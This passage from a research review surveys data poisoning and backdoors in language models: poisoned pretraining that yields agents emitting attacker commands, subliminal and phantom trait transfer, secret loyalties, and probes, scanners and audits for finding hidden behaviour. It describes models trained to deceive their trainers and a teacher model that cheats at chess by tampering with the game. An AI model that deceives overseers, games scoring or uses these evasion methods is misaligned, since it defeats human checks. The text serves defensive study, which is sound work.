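Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that attacked CLIP, tested the whole path from poisoned pretraining data to a finished agent in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, with poison only in the pretraining data. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that writes command-line commands. The models were trained first on examples, then on preferences between answers, then with rewards for commands that passed an automatic check. A backdoor succeeded if the agent produced a command that would let an attacker run programs on the user's machine.

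They compared a trigger that almost never occurs in normal text with one made of ordinary text that might appear on the intended victim's computer. The ordinary trigger worked better. With it, and with 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, the finished agents gave these results:

| Parameters | Success per try | Requests with at least one success in 32 tries | Lowest and highest of three training runs, in 32 tries |
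|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.5% and 30.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 24.4% and 83.5% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 87.9% and 96.7% |

With the rare trigger, the figures for 32 tries were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. Allowing 32 tries is reasonable for an agent that meets the same trigger many times, since an attacker may need only one success. But repetition helps less than it would if the tries were independent. With independent tries, a success rate near 50% per try would make at least one success practically certain, yet about 7% of requests never set off the backdoor in the largest models.

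The backdoor is hard to notice in normal use. On ordinary requests, the poisoned agents produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of samples, and models without poison never produced it. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, and the clean one averaged 58.3%. Testing the model before post-training would not reliably have revealed the backdoor. At that stage, the figure for 32 tries ranged from 1.3% to 85% across the three runs at the largest size, perhaps because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. It rose to 92.0% after training on clean examples and stayed there.

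The low-dose results are much weaker. When Hu and colleagues reduced the poisoned share to 0.01%, using the rare trigger and 4 billion parameters, the finished agent still produced the command at least once for 0.8% of requests. At 0.0005%, it did so for 1.4%. Less poison is unlikely to work better, and each figure comes from a single training run. In another single run, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% with a tenth as much poison as the three runs that averaged 4.0%. Results evidently vary a great deal by chance, so these runs show that a small effect can survive but don't give a reliable estimate of its size.

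Every agent Hu and colleagues tested with 250 poisoned documents scored zero. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' results, because Hu and colleagues used much shorter documents, about 200 tokens each against 1,680. Their 250 documents held about 50,000 tokens, less than a third of the total in the 100 documents that also failed in Souly and colleagues' study. Because document length varies so much between studies, the number of documents is a poor measure for comparing attacks.

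### Does size help the attacker?

Hu and colleagues found that backdoors grow stronger with model size, but Graf and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Graf's team poisoned models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over a competitor, such as one car maker over another, without needing a trigger. They then trained the models on clean chat and safety examples and measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the attacker's company.

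At a poison rate of 0.1%, pretrained models of every size moved about 19 to 21 percentage points towards the attacker's company. After the clean training, the smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 points, the 709-million-parameter model kept 0.9, and the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0. The figures after clean training come from few comparisons (20 held-out question pairs for each of three pairs of companies), but they show fairly clearly that larger models tended to keep less of the shift.

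| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | Gibberish after a trigger | A harmful command after a trigger | A general preference, with no trigger |
| Parameters | 0.6 to 13 billion | 0.6 to 4 billion | 0.065 to 1.3 billion |
| Tested after | Pretraining | Three stages of post-training | One stage of post-training |
| Measure | Rise in perplexity | At least one success in 32 tries | Shift in which answer is more probable |
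| Result with about 500,000 poisoned tokens | Success at every size (420,000 tokens) | 1.4% of requests, in one run at 4 billion | 2.3 points at 1.3 billion, down from 11.2 before post-training |

The bottom row shows how much the effect of poisoning depends on the model and behavior tested. Roughly the same amount of poison ruined a pretrained model's output after a trigger, barely affected a finished agent, and left a small bias in a chat model.

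The different measures explain part of the disagreement about size, because counting one success in 32 tries as enough makes a weak backdoor look stronger. They can't explain all of it, because Hu and colleagues' success rate per try also rose, from 0.7% to 50.9%. Their models' post-training wasn't easier either. It had more stages, and the first stage alone made five passes through its examples, compared with two for Graf and colleagues.

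The planted behaviours are probably more important. A general preference affects ordinary answers, which post-training changes a great deal, whereas a backdoor affects only inputs with the trigger, which clean post-training data doesn't contain. Other results fit this explanation. Souly and colleagues report that experiments by Zhang and colleagues in 2024 found that gibberish backdoors survived post-training, while backdoors meant to unlock harmful answers mostly did not. Safety training directly targets harmful answers but is unlikely to address gibberish. The German backdoor likewise disappeared when training addressed the choice of language.

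The explanation is still incomplete, because the preference faded even though chat and safety examples presumably contain little about car makers. How the researchers wrote the poison may explain why. Graf and colleagues used 40 handwritten question-and-answer pairs per experiment, so training the larger models must have repeated each pair thousands of times, whereas Hu and colleagues generated documents on thousands of topics. A model may learn the wording of a repeated text without learning anything it can use in a different format, and post-training changes the format. When Hu and colleagues changed only how the documents presented the same association, the success rate within 32 tries for a model with 4 billion parameters rose from 3.2% to 92.7%, a bigger effect than either study found from model size.

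Only Hu and colleagues varied model size alone, training every model on the same 100 billion tokens. Graf and colleagues used about 40 tokens per parameter, so their largest model got 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and 20 times as much poison at the same poisoning rate. A fair test would plant a triggered behaviour and a general preference in the same models, with the same number of poisoned tokens and the same post-training. Until somebody does this, developers of large models should expect triggered behaviours to be the harder problem. Neither study tested models above 4 billion parameters, far below the largest in use, so both trends could change at larger sizes.

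### What poison does to ordinary performance

An attacker might not want a backdoor at all and might simply want to make a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how performance on clean text declines as the poisoned share ε grows. They trained poisoned and clean models in matched pairs and found that the relative increase in perplexity roughly follows a power law:

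$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of the clean model}}-1\;\approx\;C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The exponent *a* tells a defender what removing poison is worth. Simple calculus suggests that it should be 2. Let θ₀ be the parameters that minimise the loss on clean data. Adding a small share of poison moves the minimum by a distance proportional to ε. The clean loss is flat at its own minimum, so a small move raises it only in proportion to the square of the distance:

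$$\theta_\varepsilon-\theta_0\approx-\varepsilon H^{-1}g,\qquad \Delta\approx\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,g^{\top}H^{-1}GH^{-1}g$$

Here *H* and *G* are the curvatures of the training loss and the evaluation loss at θ₀, and *g* is the difference between the gradients of the poison loss and the clean loss. Under this formula, removing half the poison would remove three quarters of the damage. But the exponents Halder and colleagues measured were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. The proof assumes that everything varies smoothly with ε, so that assumption must fail.

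Their candidate is rare but important examples. Their simplified model is a form of linear regression in which the size *U* of an example has a heavy tail, $P(U>t)=t^{-q}$. A smaller *q* means more extreme examples. The learning procedure caps each example's influence at τ. Lowering τ discards information from rare clean examples, but raising it gives poison more influence, so the best compromise depends on ε.

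If the number of examples is comparable to the number of features to learn, the lost information causes damage proportional to $\tau^{-q}$, and the poison adds damage proportional to $\varepsilon\tau^{2}$. With the best choice of τ, the total is proportional to $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$. If there are far more examples than features, the two errors add before squaring, so the damage is $(A\tau^{-(q-1)}+B\varepsilon\tau)^2$, and its lowest value is proportional to $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$.

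For *q* = 2, the exponents are ½ and 1, so a filter that removes 99% of the poison reduces the damage by a factor of 10 when data is scarce and 100 when it is ample. Under the smooth law, the damage falls by a factor of 10,000. Filtering helps less when data is scarce because a single poisoned example can dominate a feature that appears in only a few clean ones, whereas ample data has enough clean examples of every feature to dilute the poison.

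Simulations of the simplified model agree with these exponents. The model's link to language models is more speculative and depends on treating limited training time as a kind of cap. On that assumption, the theory predicts that the exponent starts near 1 and, as training continues, falls towards 0 in smaller models and rises above 1 in larger ones. The experiments used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do, and Halder and colleagues warn that the law may not hold for very small shares.

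The theory does not model backdoors or post-training, so it can't settle the disagreement between Graf and Hu. It does suggest why good performance on clean text is such weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Even with an exponent of ½, the 0.00016% of poison in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model would give a Δ of only about 0.0013 times *C*.

### Defences before training

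Developers can act on the sources, the documents, or the wording. Provenance is a record of where each piece of training text came from, when a crawler collected it, and who could have written it. For a dataset that lists web addresses, a cryptographic hash of each file is enough to reveal a later substitution. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages with open forms, and comparing successive crawls to find newly added text, but they did not test any of these measures. Removing every comment would block the route they studied, but it would also remove useful discussions, and nobody has measured how much that loss would harm a model.

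Using only trusted sources would be safer still, but it is hardly practical when 97% of a dataset's documents come from a general crawl. Website operators can help by requiring accounts or limiting how fast one visitor can post. WordPress, a common publishing system, runs on 85% of the pages with comments, so changing its default settings could do more than thousands of operators acting separately. Developers working in languages with little text online have a harder time preventing poisoning, because an attacker can fill a larger share of a small corpus with the same effort.

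A filter has to leave fewer poisoned documents than the near-constant number an attacker needs. If someone plants 2,500 documents like those of Souly and colleagues, a filter that catches 90% leaves 250, which was enough for their attack to work. The filter would have to catch 96% to leave only 100, which was too few. An attacker can get past any fixed catch rate by planting more documents, but a 90% filter is still worthwhile because it forces the attacker to plant ten times as many, and a larger campaign is easier to notice. Developers can also tolerate some false alarms. Deleting 1% of legitimate mail would be unacceptable in a spam filter, but a developer with more web text than it can use could probably discard 1% of it without much harm.

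The harder problem is deciding what to look for. The planted documents that worked best for Hu and colleagues read like ordinary technical prose, so a filter has little to recognise. Attackers can also run published filters on their own text and revise it. When Graf and colleagues simulated this, repeated revision did not significantly improve the text's survival, perhaps because the filters mostly judge the surrounding page. If so, the result may not apply to a filter that examines comments separately, and such a filter would need its own test against an attacker who adapts to it.

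Some developers already use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose to improve their training data. Graf and colleagues tested whether this also removes poison. They planted several kinds of poison, each in about 300 documents, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase the documents paragraph by paragraph. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and word-for-word repetition in 1.0%. Where the poison paired a trigger with harmful answers, the answers survived in 70% of documents but the trigger in only 6.7%, which would leave most of the documents useless as a backdoor. Plain claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

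At those rates, rewriting would reduce 250 gibberish documents to about three but leave about 163 of 250 false claims. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a good paraphrase is supposed to preserve what a text claims. Hu and colleagues' documents fall between these two types. They state an association in plain prose, but their backdoor also depends on exact strings, and neither study tested rewriting on these documents. The protection disappears if a developer also trains on the original pages.

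The order of the training data might help too. Many developers now finish pretraining with a phase of higher-quality text. Clean training weakened the German backdoor, so a carefully vetted final phase could weaken others, but Hu and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how poison behaves in such a phase. A developer relying on it would have to guard that smaller dataset especially well, since little clean pretraining would remain to undo a mistake.

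## Hidden behaviour that survives training, and how to look for it

Developers usually test a model on a large sample of ordinary requests. This works for faults that appear at a steady rate, but a backdoor shows up only if the sample contains the trigger. If one request in ten million contains it, a million random tests have a chance of $1-(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 10%, of including it. A developer would need about 30 million tests to raise that to 95%. Someone would also have to notice that the answer was bad, which is hard if the only sign is a small security hole in otherwise good code. If the attacker chose a string that nobody types by accident, random tests have almost no chance of including it.

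### Backdoors and safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues examined whether safety training can remove a backdoor that testing cannot find, using models that are now outdated. They trained in two kinds of backdoor. One made a model write secure code when the prompt gave one year as the current date, and insert security holes when it gave the next. The other made a model answer every request with an insult when a marker was present. They then applied the usual safety training: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training in which testers found prompts that provoked the bad behaviour and trained the model against them.

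The backdoors survived, and were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had also learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training could backfire by teaching some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, so that they stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger was present. Ordinary safety training probably failed to remove the backdoors because its data, like other clean data, didn't contain the trigger.

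Hu and colleagues trained agents on poisoned web text and confirmed that backdoors introduced during pretraining can survive later training, and that model size affects their survival. In the largest model, even a post-training stage devoted to safety preferences hardly weakened the backdoor.

The relation with size is less consistent when researchers fine-tune backdoors into finished models. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this to six models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, producing about 800 altered versions. A backdoor that made answers hostile in tone worked 85% of the time in a 4-billion-parameter model and 8% in the largest. One that made a model label harmful requests as safe worked 15% of the time at 8 billion parameters and 96% at 70 billion. The six models come from four families, so they differ in more than size. These figures measure how often the backdoors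 worked, not how long they lasted.

Hughes and colleagues also tried to remove backdoors by deleting parts of the network, on the theory that a backdoor occupies a small area while general knowledge is spread widely. Removing half of the attention heads cut one backdoor, which switched off refusals, from about 21% to 10%, but the model kept only about three quarters of its score on a general knowledge test. The hostile-tone backdoor contradicted the theory, becoming more active when they deleted 90% of the network, even though general knowledge fell to the level of guessing.

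### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up a hidden behaviour from another model. Much training data now comes from distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained students on lists of numbers from a teacher that preferred owls. The students then named owls as their favourite animal more often, even though the lists never mentioned them. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this worked only when teacher and student came from the same base model, and failed, for instance, between GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

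A short calculation explains the condition. Suppose both models start from parameters θ₀ and the teacher's trait consists of a small change Δ. The student takes one small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's on some input, and *J* describes how the outputs for that input respond to changes in the parameters. With a squared-error loss and step size η, the student's own change δ satisfies

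$$\delta=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta,\qquad \Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2}\ge 0.$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's trait, whatever the input was about. If the student starts from different parameters, its *J* also differs and the result no longer follows.

The transfer may still occur when the proof fails. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied what small models had in common and measured how likely each student was to name the teacher's animal. They counted a student as affected only if it was more likely to do so than every comparable student of an unbiased teacher.

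| What teacher and student share | Students affected | Median gain among those affected |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Not even the architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Most of these models have 160 million parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to large ones. The results do show that transfer is much stronger when teacher and student share a base model, but that it can happen without one. Tang and colleagues also found that part of the signal lies in how often each number appears. When they replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched those frequencies, students of the 160-million-parameter models still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. In models with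 a billion parameters, the same replacement kept only 5% to 36%, so a filter that compared number frequencies would probably miss most of what carries the trait in larger models.

More complicated traits than a harmless fondness for owls can pass the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names, although its training data contained neither names nor French. This student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which contain more information than finished text does. An outsider who supplies only text could not provide these probabilities, but a developer distilling one of its own models could, and would unknowingly pass on a backdoor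 in the teacher.

### Phantom Transfer and filters on training data

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tested whether a preference can also pass between unrelated models through ordinary text. They instructed a teacher model to favour a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write brief answers to everyday requests. They discarded every answer that mentioned the subject or seemed to favour it. The remaining answers, which included a temperature conversion, looked like training data for concise replies. They then fine-tuned other models on these answers and asked each one 50 versions of a question about its favourites.

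The preference usually transferred, even from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The next table gives the share of questions on which GPT-4.1 mini named the attacker's subject after each defence.

| Defence applied to the training data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 10% at random, for comparison | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Filter with a model that knows the attack and its target | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
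| Filter with a classifier trained on the actual poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Have another model rewrite every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

None of the eleven defences tested stopped the attack consistently. The filters barely distinguished poisoned data from clean data. The main filters flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, while basic versions flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of a clean set. The same kinds of filter flagged every example of a conventional backdoor with a conspicuous trigger.

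Rewriting cut the attack's success rate by more than half for three of the four subjects in the table, so Draganov and colleagues seem too pessimistic in calling its effect marginal. With only 50 questions, each figure has a standard error of up to 7 points, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 78% to 24%. Still, rewriting helped GPT-4.1 less, and a defence that leaves a 24% success rate is too weak to rely on.

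Most of the experiments also favour the attacker, because every example came from the biased teacher. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, success depended on the share that was poisoned. Draganov and colleagues contrast this with backdoors for which Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered. A developer who gets a whole fine-tuning dataset from one supplier is therefore much more exposed than one who combines data from several. Even so, a version of the attack in which the preference appeared only after a trigger worked when half of the data was clean.

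### Secret loyalties

The threat behind *Phantom Transfer* is a secret loyalty, a disposition to covertly advance a particular actor's interests. Dubiński and colleagues give the example of a model that behaves well until it has a chance to help a certain person or government unnoticed. An attacker might prefer this to a backdoor that causes obvious damage, since the model could keep helping him for years.

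An insider at the developer is well placed to plant hidden behaviour in a model. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that the original developer controls the training, the saved versions of the model, the tests and the records of where everything came from. An insider with the same access could delete the poisoned data afterwards, and an outside auditor may never have had that data.

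A secret loyalty also needs no special phrase to trigger it. In one of the backdoors that Hughes and colleagues built, the trigger was the subject of the conversation. The model wrote negatively about one famous person and normally about everything else. In the strongest version for each of the six models, 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed this person were negative. An auditor who suspected a bias against that person could find it with a few questions, but an auditor who did not know whom to ask about would have to compare the model's treatment of thousands of people, companies and governments. Some of them deserve criticism, so a negative answer would not prove bias.

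### Probes on internal activations

If neither the data nor the answers reveal a backdoor, the model's internal activity still might. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that reads them. In a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic built one from a question that had nothing to do with the trigger. The researchers asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, recorded its activations *h* after the answers "no" and "yes", and subtracted one from the other:

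$$d=h_{\text{no}}-h_{\text{yes}},\qquad \text{score}(x)=h(x)\cdot d.$$

A high score on a new prompt *x* predicts that the model is about to misbehave. This probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning a random prompt that would trigger the backdoor scored higher than a random safe prompt 99.3% of the time. It worked before the model began its answer. On a model without a backdoor, the same method found no difference between the two kinds of prompt.

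The method requires access to activations, so a customer who can only send queries cannot use it. It also detects a backdoor only when the trigger appears, so a probe can stop somebody from using a backdoor but cannot show before release that a model has none. On live traffic, false alarms would be a severe problem because triggers are so rare. If one prompt in ten million contains the trigger and the threshold wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary prompts, there will be about 10,000 false alarms for every prompt that contains the trigger.

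Hidden behaviour may not generally be this easy to detect. When Anthropic tried 1,000 random directions in place of *d*, the best reached an AUROC of 95.3%. The backdoor evidently dominated the activations so much that a random direction could sometimes detect it, and the researchers suspected that this was because of how they had inserted it.

The more recent *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had planted a harmless trigger during pretraining that made it switch from English to French. Probes trained to recognise languages classified the triggered text as English until late in the network, so a defender who monitored the middle layers for signs of French would have missed the trigger.

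Someone who already knows a backdoor's trigger can find traces of it in the model's activations. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, and found some features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But turning off a feature that detects the trigger did not necessarily stop the behaviour.

### Reconstructing the trigger

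Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for use before deployment. It needs the model's weights but no training data and no knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. The scanner works because language models tend to memorise training text. Given only the formatting markers that normally surround a conversation, a backdoored model often reproduces pieces of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects this text, cuts it into short strings and ranks them by their effect on the model. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make the output unusually predictable.

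Backdoors also tend to respond to incomplete or corrupted versions of their triggers, and in some models a single token of the original is enough. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token phrases, far too many to try, but a defender who needs to find only one token of the phrase has just 100,000 candidates.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and described its false-alarm rate as low. According to Matsuoka, it found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. That is a good result, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13, so anyone planning to scan thousands of downloads would want a much larger test.

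The scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner has more trouble with open-ended behaviour, such as writing insecure code in many forms, which was the more worrying backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a backdoor whose trigger was enthusiasm for a topic. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one had any connection to the backdoor. A scanner cannot rank a trigger that never appears in the text it collects, though this experiment did not test the complete scanner.

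Hughes and colleagues instead told the defender which behaviour to look for. Their simplest method tried about 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts each and ranked the tokens by how often they produced that behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three other methods were more sophisticated, using gradients to search for an input that would produce the behaviour, but they found general jailbreaks and never recovered the trigger.

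The comparison favours the simple method because the researchers had put the trigger on the list and inserted each candidate at the position they had used in training. A real defender would not know to do either. False alarms were also common in models that were easy to manipulate. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the median non-trigger token produced the bad behaviour 53% of the time. In a 4-billion-parameter model meant to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label.

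To separate triggers from general jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the model's internal refusal signal depends jointly on the input and the parameters. They call this quantity σ₁ and compare its value with and without a candidate *c*:

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}.$$

Planted triggers lowered the ratio, apparently because they made the model bypass its usual refusal mechanism, while the ratio for most general jailbreaks was higher. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the false alarms and lost few real triggers. The researchers knew which tokens were triggers when they examined the ratios, so the threshold still needs to be tested on models altered by someone else.

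### Auditing without knowing what to look for

An auditor may not know the trigger or the behaviour. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this situation in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed the reward models used in training would score highly, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them its objective. Three teams found the objective by questioning the model, analysing its activations and searching its training data. The fourth, which had no access to the weights or training data, failed. The exercise shows that people can find an objective they have not been told about, but it does not measure the rate of false alarms, because all the teams examined the same altered model.

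*Phantom Transfer* reports a more recent test that included a clean model for comparison. Draganov and colleagues used Petri, a tool in which one language model questions the model being tested and another judges the conversation. Petri gave poisoned and clean models nearly the same scores. Asking the model directly about its favourite things worked better. A judge flagged 100% of the checks on a model with a pro-Reagan preference that needed no trigger, but also 30% of the checks on the clean model. If that rate held across models and one model in 100 were poisoned, about 30 of the 31 models flagged would be clean. Both direct questions and a method that makes the model complete a revealing sentence did much worse when the preference depended on a trigger.

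Questioning a model sometimes reveals that it has been modified. Hughes and colleagues cite 2026 work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which some altered models admitted to the modification. But a model that admits nothing may still have been modified, because its training may never have taught it to describe the change.

### How realistic the test models are

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers altered themselves. This is a minor problem for judging whether backdoors survive training, since an attacker with similar access could do what the researchers did. It is a bigger problem for interpreting detectors' success rates. A detector that fails on a simple planted backdoor will probably fail on a better one, but a detector that succeeds may have done so only because the planted backdoor was crude.

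*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* raises the possibility that the probes caught sleeper agents because those models were too simple, as Anthropic itself suspects. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reportedly found that such probes do not generalise to deception that nobody intended to train.

Real attackers would also choose their triggers to avoid detection. Hughes and colleagues doubt that their own backdoors are the most worrying kind, and expect the dangerous ones to depend on the model's understanding of its situation, which no list of tokens can capture. They also tested whether an attacker can hide a backdoor by making the poisoned model resemble the original more closely on ordinary inputs. This worked for some models and behaviours, but it often stopped the backdoor from forming or ruined the model.

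Behaviour that arises by accident, for instance from flawed rewards, could differ from all of these, because nobody would have chosen its trigger or written examples that a scanner could recover. Dubiński and colleagues describe a model that acts well in most settings and cheats only where it can exploit the scoring. They consider such behaviour too difficult to produce and measure reliably, so they used a teacher model that cheated at chess by tampering with the game as a stand-in. Students trained on the teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The trigger was an ordinary opportunity to cheat, which a tester can create without guessing a secret phrase. For accidental behaviour, tests that offer many such opportunities may therefore be more useful than a search for triggers, provided the model does not behave differently when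 it recognises a test.

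## Fine-tuning and open weights

Fine-tuning can remove some of a model's safety training even when nobody has planted anything malicious in the data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this with two models that are now obsolete, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. They fine-tuned the models on popular public datasets of requests and helpful answers, for one pass each. They sent the models 330 requests that the developers' usage policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 grade the harm in each reply from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

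| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | Not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

Refusals of requests about malware, fraud and political campaigning weakened more than others, and larger training steps generally made things worse. A few deliberately harmful examples did far more damage than any of these datasets. These datasets may weaken refusals because the model forgets behavior they don't include, or because thousands of examples of helpfulness counteract its tendency to refuse. An insurer that fine-tunes a model on its old letters could easily miss the change, because it would mostly test the model on insurance questions.

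Newer models have the same problem. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless samples can compromise the safety of models trained to follow instructions. Microsoft researchers also reported in February 2026 that alignment remains fragile under further training.

### Alignment a few tokens deep

A group with the same lead author proposed an explanation a year later. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. They took harmful requests *x* with harmful answers *y* and compared the next-token predictions of an aligned model and its pretrained base at each position *k*:

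$$D_k=\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}\big)=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

Here π is the probability a model gives to the next token *v*, and *y*₍<ₖ₎ is the part of the harmful answer before position *k*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence *D*ₖ is zero where the two models give the same probabilities for the next token.

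Suppose each token either begins a refusal or continues the harmful answer. At the first position, the base model refuses with probability 0.10 and the aligned model with probability 0.98, so *D*₁ = 0.98 ln(0.98/0.10) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.90) ≈ 2.16. At the twentieth position, after 19 harmful tokens, the probability of refusal is 0.05 for the base model and 0.06 for the aligned one, so *D*₂₀ is only about 0.001. Qi and colleagues found that the divergence in Llama-2 and Google's Gemma was much larger in the first few tokens than in later ones.

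They also tested the reverse by making the unaligned Llama-2 base model start its replies with a few words of refusal. Its harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the words. Pretraining had already taught the model that a text which opens with a refusal seldom goes on to help. A model can therefore pass ordinary safety tests even if safety training has taught it only to open with a refusal. People who write example answers for training don't normally write half a harmful answer and then a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never reaches the harmful continuation, so it receives no penalty for it.

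The probability of a harmful answer *h* is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

$$\pi(h\mid x)=\pi(h_1\mid x)\times\pi(h_{>1}\mid x,h_1)$$

If safety training reduces the first factor to 0.02 and leaves the second at 0.95, the probability of a harmful answer is about 0.02. If fine-tuning on cheerful, helpful replies then raises the first factor to 0.6, the product becomes 0.57. If safety training had also reduced the second factor to 0.05, the product would be only 0.03.

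The proposed remedy was to train the model to break off and refuse after starting a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples of refusals to harmful requests. Half the time the refusal came first, and otherwise it followed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve usefulness. When a harmful answer had already begun, the original model continued it in 42% to 57% of cases and the retrained one in 3% to 5%. The model's win rate on a general helpfulness test fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. It also lost less safety when they later fine-tuned it on harmless data, but deliberately harmful fine-tuning could still undo its safety training.

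Their other remedy changes the fine-tuning itself. It multiplies the training signal at each token by

$$w_t=2\sigma(\beta_t\Delta_t),\qquad \Delta_t=\log\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and π_θ is the model in training. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks once the new model makes a token more probable than the original did. With β = 2, which they used for the second to fifth tokens, a tenfold increase in probability reduces the weight to 0.02. With β = 0.1, which they used after the fifth token, it is still 0.89. The model can therefore learn a new task while its openings hardly change.

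When Llama-2 was fine-tuned on a dataset of summarised conversations, this method kept its harmfulness rate at 3.2%, compared with 23.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, and the quality score fell only from 51.7 to 50.1. The loss was larger on mathematics problems, where accuracy fell from 41.7% to 37.4%. The method also worked against deliberately harmful data, but it only helps if whoever runs the training chooses to use it.

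Later work suggests that alignment can extend further into a response. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), staged preference training suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 nearly three times as much as the standard method did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn reveals a signal of harmfulness in the model's activations, which becomes clearer as a harmful answer goes on. Some of what looks like missing alignment may therefore be information the model has but doesn't use when choosing its next word.

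### Emergent misalignment

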